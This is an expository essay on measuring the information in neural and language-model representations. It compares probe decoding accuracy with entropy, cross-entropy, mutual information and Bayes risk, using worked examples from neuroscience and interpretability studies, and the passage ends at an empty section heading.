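# Decoding accuracy as a measure of the information in a representation, compared with entropy and cross-entropy

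## Representations, decoders and the quantities being compared

Decoding accuracy is the share of cases in which a rule correctly names some property of the world, or of a text, given only the internal state of a brain or a neural network. Neuroscientists compute it from the firing of neurons, and machine-learning researchers compute it from the activations of artificial networks. Both report it as evidence that the internal state carries information about the property. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) based an older and more famous measure of information on entropy, which depends on how unpredictable something is and is defined without reference to right answers. Accuracy and entropy are related, since each is the best score a forecaster can reach in some prediction problem, but they can rank two representations in opposite orders.

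### Reading a target from a representation

A *representation*, X, is the internal state under study. It is a random variable with one value for each sentence a model processes or each moment of a brain recording. The *target*, Y, is the property someone wants to read from X, and it takes one of k values. A *decoder* is a function f that turns a value of X into a guess at Y. Language model researchers usually call it a *probe*.

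A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran whole sentences through 25 models, recorded the activations at one word after every layer, and fitted separate probes at each layer to predict that word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Here X is the list of activations at one layer and Y is the inflectional category. The simpler of their two kinds of probe was linear. For each category, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the category with the highest total. Its accuracy on English words was roughly 90 to 100 percent across the layers.

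Training a probe does not change the model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a linear classifier learns to predict which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into a model's activations. The model's weights stay fixed while the classifier trains, and accuracy is measured on trials outside the training set. If training could also change the model, a high score might only show that the model can learn the task.

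*Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports recordings of neurons in the hippocampus of marmosets, a kind of small monkey, as they moved about a maze. X lists each neuron's firing rate over a 200-millisecond window, and Y is the animal's location, one of four zones. The decoder, a support vector machine, is again linear, so it separates the zones with flat boundaries through the space of firing rates.

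Interpreting either kind of result requires knowing how well one could guess without the representation. The *base rate* is the probability of the most common target value, which is also the accuracy of guessing that value every time. The samples in the marmoset study are balanced across the four zones, so the base rate is 0.25. An accuracy of 0.85 there would be an *accuracy gain* (accuracy minus base rate) of 0.60. If the target took one value 80 percent of the time, the same accuracy would be a gain of only 0.05.

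Current work on language models often makes this comparison directly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots probe accuracy layer by layer for five targets in the model Qwen3-1.7B, with a dotted line at each target's base rate. For one target, whether the model refused a question or answered it wrongly, the paper also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.874, good evidence that it was doing more than guessing "wrong" every time. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced plain accuracy on test sets of single sentences, partly because some of those sets had unequal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used the probability that a random grammatical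 sentence gets a higher probe score than a random ungrammatical one, counting ties as half.

### The decoder class, and the best decoder in it

Suppose a neuron fires 0, 1 or 2 spikes in a short window, each equally often, and the animal is in the left arm of a maze exactly when the count is 1. How accurately can a decoder tell from this neuron whether the animal is in the left arm?

Decoding accuracy depends on what the decoder is allowed to do. A linear decoder with one number as input can only cut the number line once and label one side "left". Wherever the cut goes, the decoder misclassifies at least one of the three counts, so its best accuracy is 2/3. That is also the base rate, achieved by always answering "not left", so by this standard the neuron is useless. A decoder allowed two cuts can reach an accuracy of 1.

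So a statement about decoding accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies the *decoder class*, F, the set of functions from which the decoder is chosen. This choice also matters in practice. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) compared several decoders that predicted the position of rats from the same recording of 46 hippocampal neurons. Because position was a continuous quantity, they scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in position that a decoder accounts for. A linear filter reached 0.35 and a recurrent neural network 0.62, so someone who tried only the linear filter would have judged the neurons much less informative about position. In *Comparison of Classifiers for Decoding Sensory and Cognitive Information*, Astrand, Enel and colleagues (2014) likewise ran six classifiers on spiking activity from one area of monkey cortex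 to compare how well each recovered the position of a visual cue.

Allowing the decoder to be any function is about right when the question is how much information a population of neurons carries in any form, and Glaser and colleagues recommend powerful methods for that question. But they also point out that a strong enough decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, which has information about the whole visual scene, and this would not show that the retina's purpose is to classify images. Restricting the decoder to a narrow class of functions tests something more specific. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the linear probe as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible.

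Once F is fixed, there is a best accuracy in it:

Acc_F(X;Y) = sup over f in F of Pr[f(X) = Y]

The supremum, "sup", is the least number that no decoder in the class exceeds. It replaces the maximum because some classes contain decoders that get arbitrarily close to a limit but none that reaches it.

The best accuracy in a class of decoders is not observed directly. An experimenter has one decoder, fitted to one training sample, and the fraction of test cases it got right. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses separate symbols for the best accuracy and the measured one, a distinction worth keeping because the gap can be large. In the earlier example of the neuron with three spike counts, now with two cuts allowed, about 13 percent of training samples of five trials will contain no count of 2. The right rule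 and the rule "left whenever there is at least one spike" then fit the training sample equally well, but the second is correct only 2/3 of the time, while the best accuracy in the class is 1.

More data would fix that failure, but not a mismatch between what the fitting procedure minimises and what accuracy measures. Li and Subramani fit their linear probe by minimising squared error, and Wang and colleagues fit theirs by minimising log loss (discussed below), both with a penalty on large weights. Neither procedure directly minimises the number of mistakes.

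The true accuracy of a fitted decoder is therefore a lower bound on the best accuracy in its class. *Information in small neuronal ensemble activity in the hippocampal CA1*, a 2009 study of rats, similarly describes its linear classifier as a way to assess a lower bound on the information available in a single trial. However, the fraction correct on a small test set can exceed the true accuracy by chance.

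### Entropy and its relatives, in bits

Shannon's measures are built on the surprise, or information content, of individual events. An event with probability p has information content −log p, so rarer events have more. Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, lists requirements that only the logarithm meets, up to the choice of base. Information content should depend only on the probability, vary smoothly with it, be zero for a certain event, and add up across independent events. The base sets the unit, which is *bits* for base 2 and *nats* for base e. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Logarithms here are to base 2 unless nats are mentioned.

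*Entropy* is the average information content of a random variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

For a fair coin, each side has content −log 0.5 = 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 is easier to predict, and its entropy is lower. Heads has content 0.322 bits and tails 2.322 bits, so the average is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits (or 0.500 nats). A coin with two heads has entropy zero. The entropy of k equally likely values is log k, the largest possible for k values, so the entropy for the marmoset's four balanced zones is 2 bits.

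Now suppose a forecaster has to state probabilities q for the coin before each toss, and pays −log q(y) when outcome y occurs. This payment is the *log loss*. The average payment, when the outcomes really follow p, is the *cross-entropy*:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, a 50:50 forecast has a loss of 1 bit on every toss. Forecasting the true probabilities gives an average loss of 0.722 bits, the lowest possible. A forecast of 99 percent heads has almost no loss when the coin lands heads but a loss of 6.644 bits when it lands tails. Its average loss is 1.340 bits, which is worse than 50:50 even though the forecast correctly favours heads. If a forecast gives tails a probability of zero, its expected loss is infinite.

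The excess over the best possible average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The 50:50 forecaster has an excess of 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits and the overconfident one 0.618 bits. This excess, the KL divergence, is never negative, and is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Swapping the true and forecast probabilities can change it. If the coin is fair and the forecaster says 80 percent heads, the cross-entropy is 1.322 bits and the excess is 0.322 bits, a little more than the 0.278 bits for a 50:50 forecast of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time.

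All of this concerns Y alone. To bring in a representation, let Y be a fair coin toss that happens out of sight, and let X be a report of the result that is correct 80 percent of the time, whichever side came up. After the report, the probabilities are 0.8 for the side it named and 0.2 for the other. The entropy that remains is 0.722 bits whichever report came, so the average is 0.722 too. That average is the *conditional entropy*:

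H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log p(y|x)

*Mutual information* is the drop:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the unreliable report, the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. This equals the 50:50 forecaster's excess because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the probabilities of Y after seeing X and the probabilities before, and both cases compare 50:50 with the correct probabilities of 80:20. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and swapping X and Y doesn't change it.

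In the same set-up, the best guess repeats the report and is right 80 percent of the time. The base rate is 0.5, so the gain in accuracy is 0.30, which is close to the mutual information of 0.278 bits only by coincidence. If the report is correct 95 percent of the time, the gain is 0.45 and the mutual information is 0.714 bits.

Conditional entropy and mutual information do not depend on F. They are calculated from the true probabilities p(y|x), whatever their shape, and so do not restrict the forecasts. For the neuron with three spike counts, X determines Y, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of Y, 0.918 bits, even though the accuracy gain of the best one-cut decoder was zero.

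### How decoding accuracy became evidence of information

Shannon's theory was about communication over noisy channels. Effenberger dates its use on neural systems to the 1950s and notes that scarce data and limited computers long restricted this work. Neuroscientists also adopted a more direct method, which is to fit a classifier and count its correct answers. *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts* used linear decoders "to assess the amount of information about the cue location" in spike counts. Rodriguez, Aoun and colleagues (2026), in *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, asked whether they could decode spatial information from mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition, though they scored their decoders by squared distance rather than accuracy. The practice is newer in language processing. Belinkov,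 in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers soon took high accuracy to mean that a network stored a property in readable form, and low accuracy to mean that the property was missing or unusable. Belinkov fairly complains that they often used terms like "quality" and "readability" without defining them precisely.

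Chen and colleagues needed a way to test whether neurons in mice encode location differently during a task than during free movement. They preferred decoding accuracy partly because they find it much easier to interpret than information-theoretic quantities. In an appendix, they define the best accuracy over a decoder class, prove that it has several properties one would want from a measure of information, and present it, like entropy and cross-entropy, as the solution to a prediction problem.

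## The best decoding accuracy and its four properties

The properties that Chen and colleagues prove for the best accuracy, Acc_F(X;Y), form a theorem with four parts:

1. The best accuracy is never negative.
2. If X is independent of Y, the best accuracy equals the base rate, and no other representation has a lower one.
3. If Y = f(X) for some decoder f in F, the best accuracy is 1.
4. Adding features to X never lowers the best accuracy.

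The first and third parts need very little proof. The second needs an assumption that Chen and colleagues do not state, and even with it the measure does not detect some kinds of information.

### Non-negativity and the maximum of 1

Accuracy is a probability, so it cannot be negative. The same property is more useful for mutual information, where zero means that X and Y are independent. Zero accuracy does not imply independence, because if a decoder is always wrong about a target with two values, reversing its answers makes it always right.

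The third part holds because if f is in F and Y = f(X), then f is always right, and no accuracy can exceed 1. The condition that f is in F matters. For the neuron that fires 0, 1 or 2 spikes, the spike count determines whether the animal is in the left arm, but the best accuracy with a single cut is only 2/3.

The converse is not quite true, because the supremum can be 1 even when no decoder in F is perfect. Suppose X is 0 half the time and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, and Y is "yes" exactly when X is above 0. A decoder that answers "yes" when X exceeds a threshold t, from 0 to 1, is wrong only when X is positive but no greater than t, so its accuracy is 1 − t/2. If F consists of all such decoders with t above 0, the best accuracy is 1, but no decoder in F reaches it.

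### Independence and constant decoders

For the second part, write π_y for the probability that Y = y, and take any decoder f. If X is independent of Y, so is the guess f(X), and therefore

Pr[f(X) = Y] = Σ Pr[f(X) = y] π_y, summing over the values y.

This is a weighted average of the π_y, with weights that add up to 1, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the base rate. So far the argument works for any decoder class. Chen and colleagues then note that the constant decoder, which always answers with the most common value, reaches the base rate. It does so on every representation, so no representation can have a best accuracy below the base rate.

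But this last step only works if the constant decoder is in F. Suppose F contains just two decoders, "copy the bit" and "flip the bit". Let Y be 1 with probability 0.8, and let X be a fair bit independent of Y. Both decoders are right half the time, so the best accuracy is 0.5, below the base rate of 0.8. If X is instead always 1, it is still independent of Y, but copying it is right 80 percent of the time. So two representations that carry no information about Y can have different best accuracies.

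This class can arise in practice. If the bit X takes the values −1 and +1, a linear classifier without an intercept (a constant added to the weighted sum) predicts from the sign of wX, so it copies the bit when the weight w is positive and flips it when w is negative. Adding an intercept solves the problem, because the weight can then be zero and the intercept alone determines the prediction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use a similar condition, which they call "optional ignorance", in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. The paper defines V-information, the counterpart of mutual information for a restricted family of forecasters. If any forecaster in the family issues a distribution over Y for some value of X, the family must also contain a forecaster that issues that distribution for every value of X. The proof that V-information is never negative requires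 this condition, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues note that many machine-learning models satisfy it.

Optional ignorance would not be enough for the theorem about accuracy, which requires the class to contain the constant decoder for the most common value. A class whose only member always answers "0" satisfies optional ignorance, yet has an accuracy of 0.2 on the target above. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement over the best forecast that the same family can make without X, so a poor family also has a poor baseline.

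The missing assumption matters less when the target values are equally common. Every π_y is then 1/k, so every decoder has an accuracy of 1/k on an independent representation, whether or not F contains constants. Chen and colleagues resample their mouse data so that the three zones of the maze are equally common, so their experiment avoids this problem. Even with a balanced target, the best accuracy in a class without constants could be below 1/k on a representation that depends on Y. For example, if F contains only "copy" and X is always the opposite of Y, the best accuracy is 0.

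### Adding features

The fourth part compares a representation X₁, a list of numbers such as the spike counts of some neurons, with one that adds a second list, X₂. The decoders for the longer list take more inputs, so they form a different class, G. Chen and colleagues do state the condition they need here, which is that for every f in F, some g in G must give the same answer as f whatever the values in X₂.

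Their proof takes the best decoder in F and finds its match in G. A best decoder may not exist, as in the threshold example, but the proof is easy to fix. Every f in F has a match in G with the same accuracy, so the best accuracy in G is at least the accuracy of every f in F, and hence at least the supremum of those accuracies.

The condition fails if the decoder has to use the new features. Suppose X₁ is one neuron's spike count, which is 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off, and the light is on half the time. Reading this neuron alone gives an accuracy of 1. Now suppose we add a second neuron that fires 0 or 1 spikes at random, and the decoder can only compare the total count with a threshold. A total of 0 means the light is off and a total of 2 means it is on, but a total of 1 occurs equally often in both cases, so the best accuracy falls to 0.75. A decoder that can weight each neuron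 separately can still reach an accuracy of 1 by giving the second neuron a weight of zero.

Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves a much more general version for a decision maker who may use only certain rules. He compares an observation with a degraded version of it. If the decision maker may always degrade the original observation and then apply any rule allowed for the degraded one, the original cannot lead to a higher minimum risk. Dropping X₂ is one way to degrade (X₁, X₂). The argument requires only that every option available with the degraded observation is also available with the original, so it applies to log loss as well as accuracy.

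The constant-decoder condition is a special case of the condition for adding features. With no features, the only possible decoders are constants, and the best of them has an accuracy equal to the base rate. The decoders for X must include these constants to guarantee that adding X never lowers the best accuracy below the base rate.

These properties apply to the best accuracy that any decoder in the class can reach. A decoder fitted to a small sample can easily become less accurate when noise features are added, even if the class includes decoders that ignore those features.

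### Subtracting the base rate

The accuracy gain is the best decoding accuracy minus the base rate. If F contains the constant decoders, the gain is never negative, and it is zero for every independent representation. Without them, it can be negative. For example, it is −0.3 when F contains only "copy" and "flip" and the representation is the independent fair bit.

The top of the scale still depends on the target, since the gain cannot exceed 1 minus the base rate. Goodman and Kruskal (1954), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, divide by this maximum to get a coefficient they call lambda:

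λ = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

Lambda, credited to the statistician Louis Guttman, is the proportion of errors in predicting Y that knowing X eliminates. It places no restriction on the decoder. It is 1 when X determines Y, and undefined if Y has only one value. An accuracy of 0.85 gives a lambda of 0.80 if the base rate is 0.25, but only 0.25 if the base rate is 0.80.

Neither adjustment makes data sets comparable when they have different mixes of cases. Goodman and Kruskal give an example of two hospitals where treatment has the same effect: 95.5 percent of treated patients live, compared with 25 percent of untreated patients. The first hospital treats 88 percent of its patients, and the second treats only 44 percent. At both hospitals, the best rule is to predict that treated patients live and untreated patients die.

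At the first hospital, this rule is right 93 percent of the time and the base rate is 87 percent, so the gain is 0.06. At the second, the rule is right 84 percent of the time and the base rate is 56 percent, so the gain is 0.28. Lambda also differs between the hospitals, at 0.46 and 0.64. Mutual information has the same problem, at 0.225 and 0.418 bits. Goodman and Kruskal suggest recalculating lambda as if both hospitals treated half their patients, which gives 0.63 for each.

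### Zero gain without independence

The gain is zero whenever X and Y are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.7 when X = 0. Only four decoders are possible for a single bit. Always answering 1 has an accuracy of 0.8, copying X has 0.6, flipping it has 0.4, and always answering 0 has 0.2. The best accuracy, 0.8, is the base rate, so the gain is zero even when every decoder is allowed.

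X does carry information about Y, though. The entropy of Y is 0.722 bits before we know X, 0.469 bits if X = 1, and 0.881 bits if X = 0. The average after learning X is 0.675 bits, so the mutual information is 0.047 bits. Knowing X would help someone bet on Y at varying odds, but it wouldn't help someone who only had to name the more likely value.

In general, with all decoders allowed, the gain is zero exactly when a single value of Y is the best guess for every value of X. For a target with two values, the best guess has an accuracy equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of one of them. Plotted against p, this accuracy forms a V. In the example, X moves p from 0.8 to 0.9 or 0.7, which are on the same side of the V, so the increase and the decrease in accuracy cancel out. Entropy is curved, so its changes don't cancel out, and knowing X reduces the log loss.

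Merging categories can hide even a perfect relationship in this way. In another of Goodman and Kruskal's examples, X and Y each have four equally likely values and X determines Y, so the accuracy is 1 and the base rate is 0.25. Suppose an experimenter merges three values of X and three values of Y, so that each variable has one common value and one rare one, and does so in a way that the rare value of X always goes with the common value of Y. When X has its common value, Y has its common value two times out of three. The best guess is therefore always Y's common value, which gives an accuracy of 0.75, the same as the new base rate. The gain over the base rate has fallen from 0.75 to zero, though the merged variables still share 0.123 bits of information.

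*Measuring association between nominal categorical variables*, which proposes an alternative to lambda, calls it a "widely recognized limitation" that lambda can be zero when the variables aren't independent. Goodman and Kruskal knew this and didn't consider it a fault. They built lambda to measure how much X helps in predicting Y, so they want it to be zero when X doesn't help. They add that every measure of association they know of is open to the same kind of criticism. Mutual information isn't open to this particular one, since it is zero only at independence. Their defence is sound for questions about choosing the likeliest value, but it fails when a researcher uses chance-level accuracy as evidence that a representation has no information about the target, because that claim is about independence.

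### When a new feature leaves accuracy unchanged

By the fourth part of the theorem, new features never lower the best accuracy, but they may not raise it even when they are informative. In the earlier example of the hidden coin toss, suppose that several people now report the result. Each is wrong with probability 0.2, and their errors are independent given the result.

With one report, the accuracy is 0.80 and the information is 0.278 bits, as found earlier. A second report agrees with the first 68 percent of the time, and the side they both indicate is then correct with probability 0.64/0.68 = 0.941. In the other 32 percent of cases, the reports disagree and the two sides of the coin are equally likely again. The accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same as with one report. It doesn't improve because the second report either confirms the guess the decoder would have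 made anyway or leaves it with no better option than sticking with the first report.

The remaining entropy is 0.323 bits when the two reports agree and 1 bit when they disagree, for an average of 0.539 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.461 bits. The second report adds 0.182 bits because it lets us tell which guesses are nearly certain and which are no better than chance.

A third report breaks ties, so a majority vote is now better than any single report:

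| Number of reports | Best accuracy | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.594 |

Each report adds less information than the one before, but the accuracy rises by 0.300, then by 0, then by 0.096. A researcher who added neurons one at a time until accuracy stopped rising would stop too early here. Mutual information stays the same only when the new feature is independent of the target given the features already present.

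### Symmetry and additivity

Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), but accuracy gain is not. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, X gives no gain in predicting Y, but Y gives a gain of 0.10 in predicting X. The best guess is X = 1 when Y = 1 and X = 0 when Y = 0, which is right with probability 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, against a base rate of 0.50.

Goodman and Kruskal found a milder asymmetry in data on 6,800 men. Knowing hair colour eliminates 22.4 percent of the errors in guessing eye colour, and knowing eye colour eliminates 19.2 percent of those in guessing hair colour. Accuracy gain is asymmetric even when every decoder is allowed, whereas V-information can be asymmetric only if the family of forecasters is restricted.

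Another property of mutual information is the *chain rule*:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

The last term is the information that X₂ adds, on average, for someone who already knows X₁. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same rule applies to a target with two parts. If all decoders are allowed, accuracy gain obeys the rule for features, since the contribution of X₂ is the rise in accuracy when X₂ is added to X₁. But it doesn't obey the rule for targets. For example, suppose two independent fair coins each have their own report, which is right 80 percent of the time. The gain is 0.30 for each coin, and knowing how one coin landed doesn't change the gain for the other. The rule would therefore give a gain of 0.60 for naming both coins correctly, but the accuracy is 0.64 and the base rate is 0.25, so the gain is 0.39. The mutual information for both coins is 0.556 bits, twice that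 for one coin.

Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, names non-negativity and additivity as the intuitive properties that characterise mutual information. He examined four measures of the information that neurons carry about one particular stimulus. None had both properties, though all four were additive over the neural responses. Accuracy gain has a similar limitation, as it is non-negative and additive over responses, but not additive over targets.

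Taking the logarithm of a ratio makes the measure additive for independent targets. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) reviews measures of how much a system's output reveals about a secret. If an adversary has one guess at the secret, the "additive leakage" is this report's accuracy gain with every decoder allowed. The "multiplicative leakage" is the logarithm of the ratio of the accuracy to the base rate. For one coin it is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits, and for two it is log(0.64/0.25) = 1.356 bits, exactly double. But it is zero whenever the accuracy gain is zero, so it misses the same information that the gain does.

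One also has to average the accuracy over outputs before taking the logarithm. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a secret with two values, one of which has probability 2/3. A third of the time the system's output reveals the secret, and otherwise it leaves the two values equally likely. The average accuracy is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the base rate, so the multiplicative leakage is zero. If one instead takes the negative logarithm of the accuracy for each output and then averages, the result is 0.667 bits, up from 0.585 bits before the output, which would mean that the adversary lost information by seeing the output.

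### Axioms for information measures

These failures raise the question of which properties a measure of information must have. Allen (2008), in *The Category-Theoretic Arithmetic of Information*, proposes five axioms for the information that passes through a communication system. One is additivity over independent messages, which accuracy gain does not satisfy, as the two coins show. Under another, three systems can together convey no more about the same message than what the first and second convey together, plus what the second and third convey together, minus what the second conveys alone.

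For the three reports on one coin, this axiom would limit the accuracy gain to 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.30, but the actual gain is 0.396. The mutual information between the reports and the coin is 0.594 bits, within the axiom's limit of 0.643. Failing this test is not decisive evidence against accuracy, however, because mutual information with a target can fail it too. If Y is whether two independent fair bits differ, neither bit alone carries any information about Y, but together they carry one bit.

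Alvim and colleagues ask for less. They start from a measure of how exposed a secret is before the adversary sees anything, which for one guess is the base rate. The measure afterwards is the average exposure over the possible outputs, which is the best accuracy with all decoders allowed. They prove that for measures averaged in this way, three conditions are equivalent:

- Seeing an output never lowers the measure on average.
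- Processing the output never raises it.
- The original measure is convex, meaning that its value for a mixture of two distributions is never above the same mixture of its values for each.

The base rate is convex, so accuracy satisfies all three.

This equivalence does not hold for restricted decoder classes, because the averaging assumes that the decoder can make the best guess for each value of X separately. Doing so for the neuron with three spike counts would give an accuracy of 1, but a decoder with one cut cannot guess correctly for all three counts. Restricted classes therefore need separate conditions, such as being able to ignore features, and processing X can raise their best accuracy.

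When all decoders are allowed, Shannon entropy satisfies the same axioms with the inequalities reversed, because it measures uncertainty instead of exposure. Alvim and colleagues also show that every continuous, convex measure of exposure is the best expected reward in some guessing game. Their axioms therefore allow both accuracy and entropy, and the choice between them depends on which game and reward suit the question.

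## Accuracy and entropy as best scores in prediction problems

Suppose an animal spends half its time in zone A of a maze, a quarter in zone B, and an eighth in each of zones C and D. A forecaster who knows these proportions but cannot see the animal has to predict where it is. The forecaster's best possible score is an entropy under one scoring rule and an accuracy under another.

### The best forecast under each rule

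Under log loss, the forecaster states a probability q(y) for each zone, and the loss is −log q(y) for the zone where the animal is. A forecaster who states the true proportions has a loss of 1 bit when the animal is in A, 2 bits when it is in B, and 3 bits when it is in C or D. The average loss is 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of the animal's location.

To prove that no other forecast does better, take any forecast q and subtract the average loss of the true probabilities p from the average loss of q. The difference is the KL divergence, Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]. For any positive number z, ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the values of y that can occur gives

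Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0.

The left side is minus the divergence, in nats, so the divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals p everywhere.

This result is known as Gibbs' inequality. Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves it with calculus instead, which shows more clearly why it holds. Raising q(y) a little reduces the expected loss at a rate proportional to p(y)/q(y). If this ratio is higher for one zone than for another, moving some probability from the second zone to the first improves the forecast. So the ratios are all equal at the best forecast. Since p and q both add up to 1, every ratio must be 1.

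The lowest expected log loss is therefore the entropy, H(p), and the expected loss of any other forecast, q, is the cross-entropy, H(p, q). A forecast of 25 percent for every zone has an expected loss of 2 bits, 0.25 bits more than the entropy.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe an equivalent game in which the player chooses a string of binary digits to stand for each zone, and the player's loss is the string's length. No string may be the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 for A, B, C and D have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the same as the losses of the true forecast, so the average length is 1.75. A string of length L corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so using two digits for every zone corresponds to the 25 percent forecast. When the true probabilities are not powers of 1/2, the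 average length per observation can only approach the entropy, which the player achieves by encoding many observations together.

Under zero-one loss, the forecaster names one zone and pays 1 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right. Naming zone a has an expected loss of 1 − p(a), so the best choice is the most probable zone, and the lowest expected loss is

1 − max p(y),

which is 0.5 here. Choosing at random cannot reduce this. A forecaster who named each zone as often as the animal visits it would be right only 34 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.125²), against 50 percent for always naming A.

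### The minimum expected loss as an entropy

The same construction works for any loss. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y, and define

H_ℓ(p) = min over actions a of Σ p(y) ℓ(y, a),

with an infimum in place of the minimum if no action reaches it. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied functions of this kind in 1962 as measures of uncertainty, and Grünwald and Dawid call them generalised entropies.

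*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) gives three examples of generalized entropy. Log loss gives Shannon entropy, and zero-one loss gives one minus the largest probability. For a numerical outcome with squared-error loss, the best prediction is the mean, and the entropy is the variance. The R² that Glaser and colleagues used to compare decoders of rats' positions is therefore the share of this entropy that a decoder removes.

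A graph makes the relationship between entropy and cross-entropy easier to see. If a coin has probability p of landing heads, the expected loss of a fixed forecast is p times the loss for heads plus (1 − p) times the loss for tails, so its graph against p is a straight line. Each forecast has its own line, and the generalised entropy at each p is the height of the lowest line there. The generalised entropy is therefore concave, meaning that its graph can bend downwards, like an arch, but never upwards.

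Under log loss, the entropy plotted against the true probability p is a smooth arch, and the cross-entropy of a forecast q is a straight line that touches the arch only at p = q. The gap between them at any p is the KL divergence. For a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, the entropy is 0.722 bits, and the cross-entropy of a forecast of 99 percent heads is 1.340 bits. Conversely, van Rooyen (2025) shows in *On Experiments* that the tangents to any concave function give the losses of a scoring rule under which stating the true probabilities is a best forecast.

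Under zero-one loss there are only two lines, one for guessing heads and one for guessing tails. Taking the lower line at each p gives a triangle that peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5.

Now suppose the forecaster sees a representation X before acting. The forecaster may choose a different action for each value of X, so the lowest expected loss is the average of the entropies that remain:

H_ℓ(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H_ℓ(p(·|x)).

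This is the Bayes risk. The information that X provides about Y, for someone who faces this loss, is the reduction in Bayes risk:

I_ℓ(X;Y) = H_ℓ(Y) − H_ℓ(Y|X).

It is never negative, because the original probabilities are the average of the probabilities after seeing X, and a concave function's value at an average of points is at least the average of its values at those points.

For example, let X be a neuron that fires exactly when the animal is in zone A. If it fires, the location is certain. If it is silent, the animal is in B with probability 1/2 and in C or D with probability 1/4 each, which leaves an entropy of 1.5 bits and an error rate of 0.5. The neuron is silent half the time, so the average entropy is 0.75 bits and the average error rate is 0.25. The neuron therefore reduces the expected log loss by 1 bit and the expected zero-one loss by 0.25.

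The reduction in log loss is the mutual information. The reduction in zero-one loss is (1 − base rate) − (1 − Acc), which is the accuracy gain when every decoder is allowed. The error, 1 − Acc, therefore corresponds to the conditional entropy H(Y|X), and the accuracy gain corresponds to I(X;Y):

| Quantity | Log loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss without X | Entropy | 1 − base rate |
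| Lowest expected loss with X | Conditional entropy | Error, 1 − Acc |
| Reduction from knowing X | Mutual information | Accuracy gain |
| Expected loss of forecast q when outcomes follow p | Cross-entropy | 1 − p(top choice of q) |
| Excess of that loss over the lowest | KL divergence | p(top choice of p) − p(top choice of q) |

For a target with two equally likely values, van Rooyen shows that the accuracy gain is half the largest difference that the target's value can make to the probability of an event that depends only on X. For example, if X is a report of a coin toss that is right 80 percent of the time, the event "the report is heads" has probability 0.8 if the coin landed heads and 0.2 if it landed tails. This difference of 0.6 is the largest for any event, so the gain is 0.30.

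The reduction in Bayes risk shares some properties with mutual information for every loss function. Gottwald and Braun (2024) prove in *On the Structure of Information* that this reduction is zero when X and Y are independent and that it obeys the chain rule for features, as the accuracy gain does.

Adding noise to a representation also cannot reduce the Bayes risk under any loss function, as Xu and Raginsky show in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020). The converse is the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, which van Rooyen also proves. If one representation is at least as good as another for every loss function and every set of target probabilities, the second is equivalent to a noisy version of the first. When neither representation is a noisy version of the other, the first is better for some loss functions and the second for others, so no single measure can give a ranking that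 suits every user.

### Chen and colleagues' analogy

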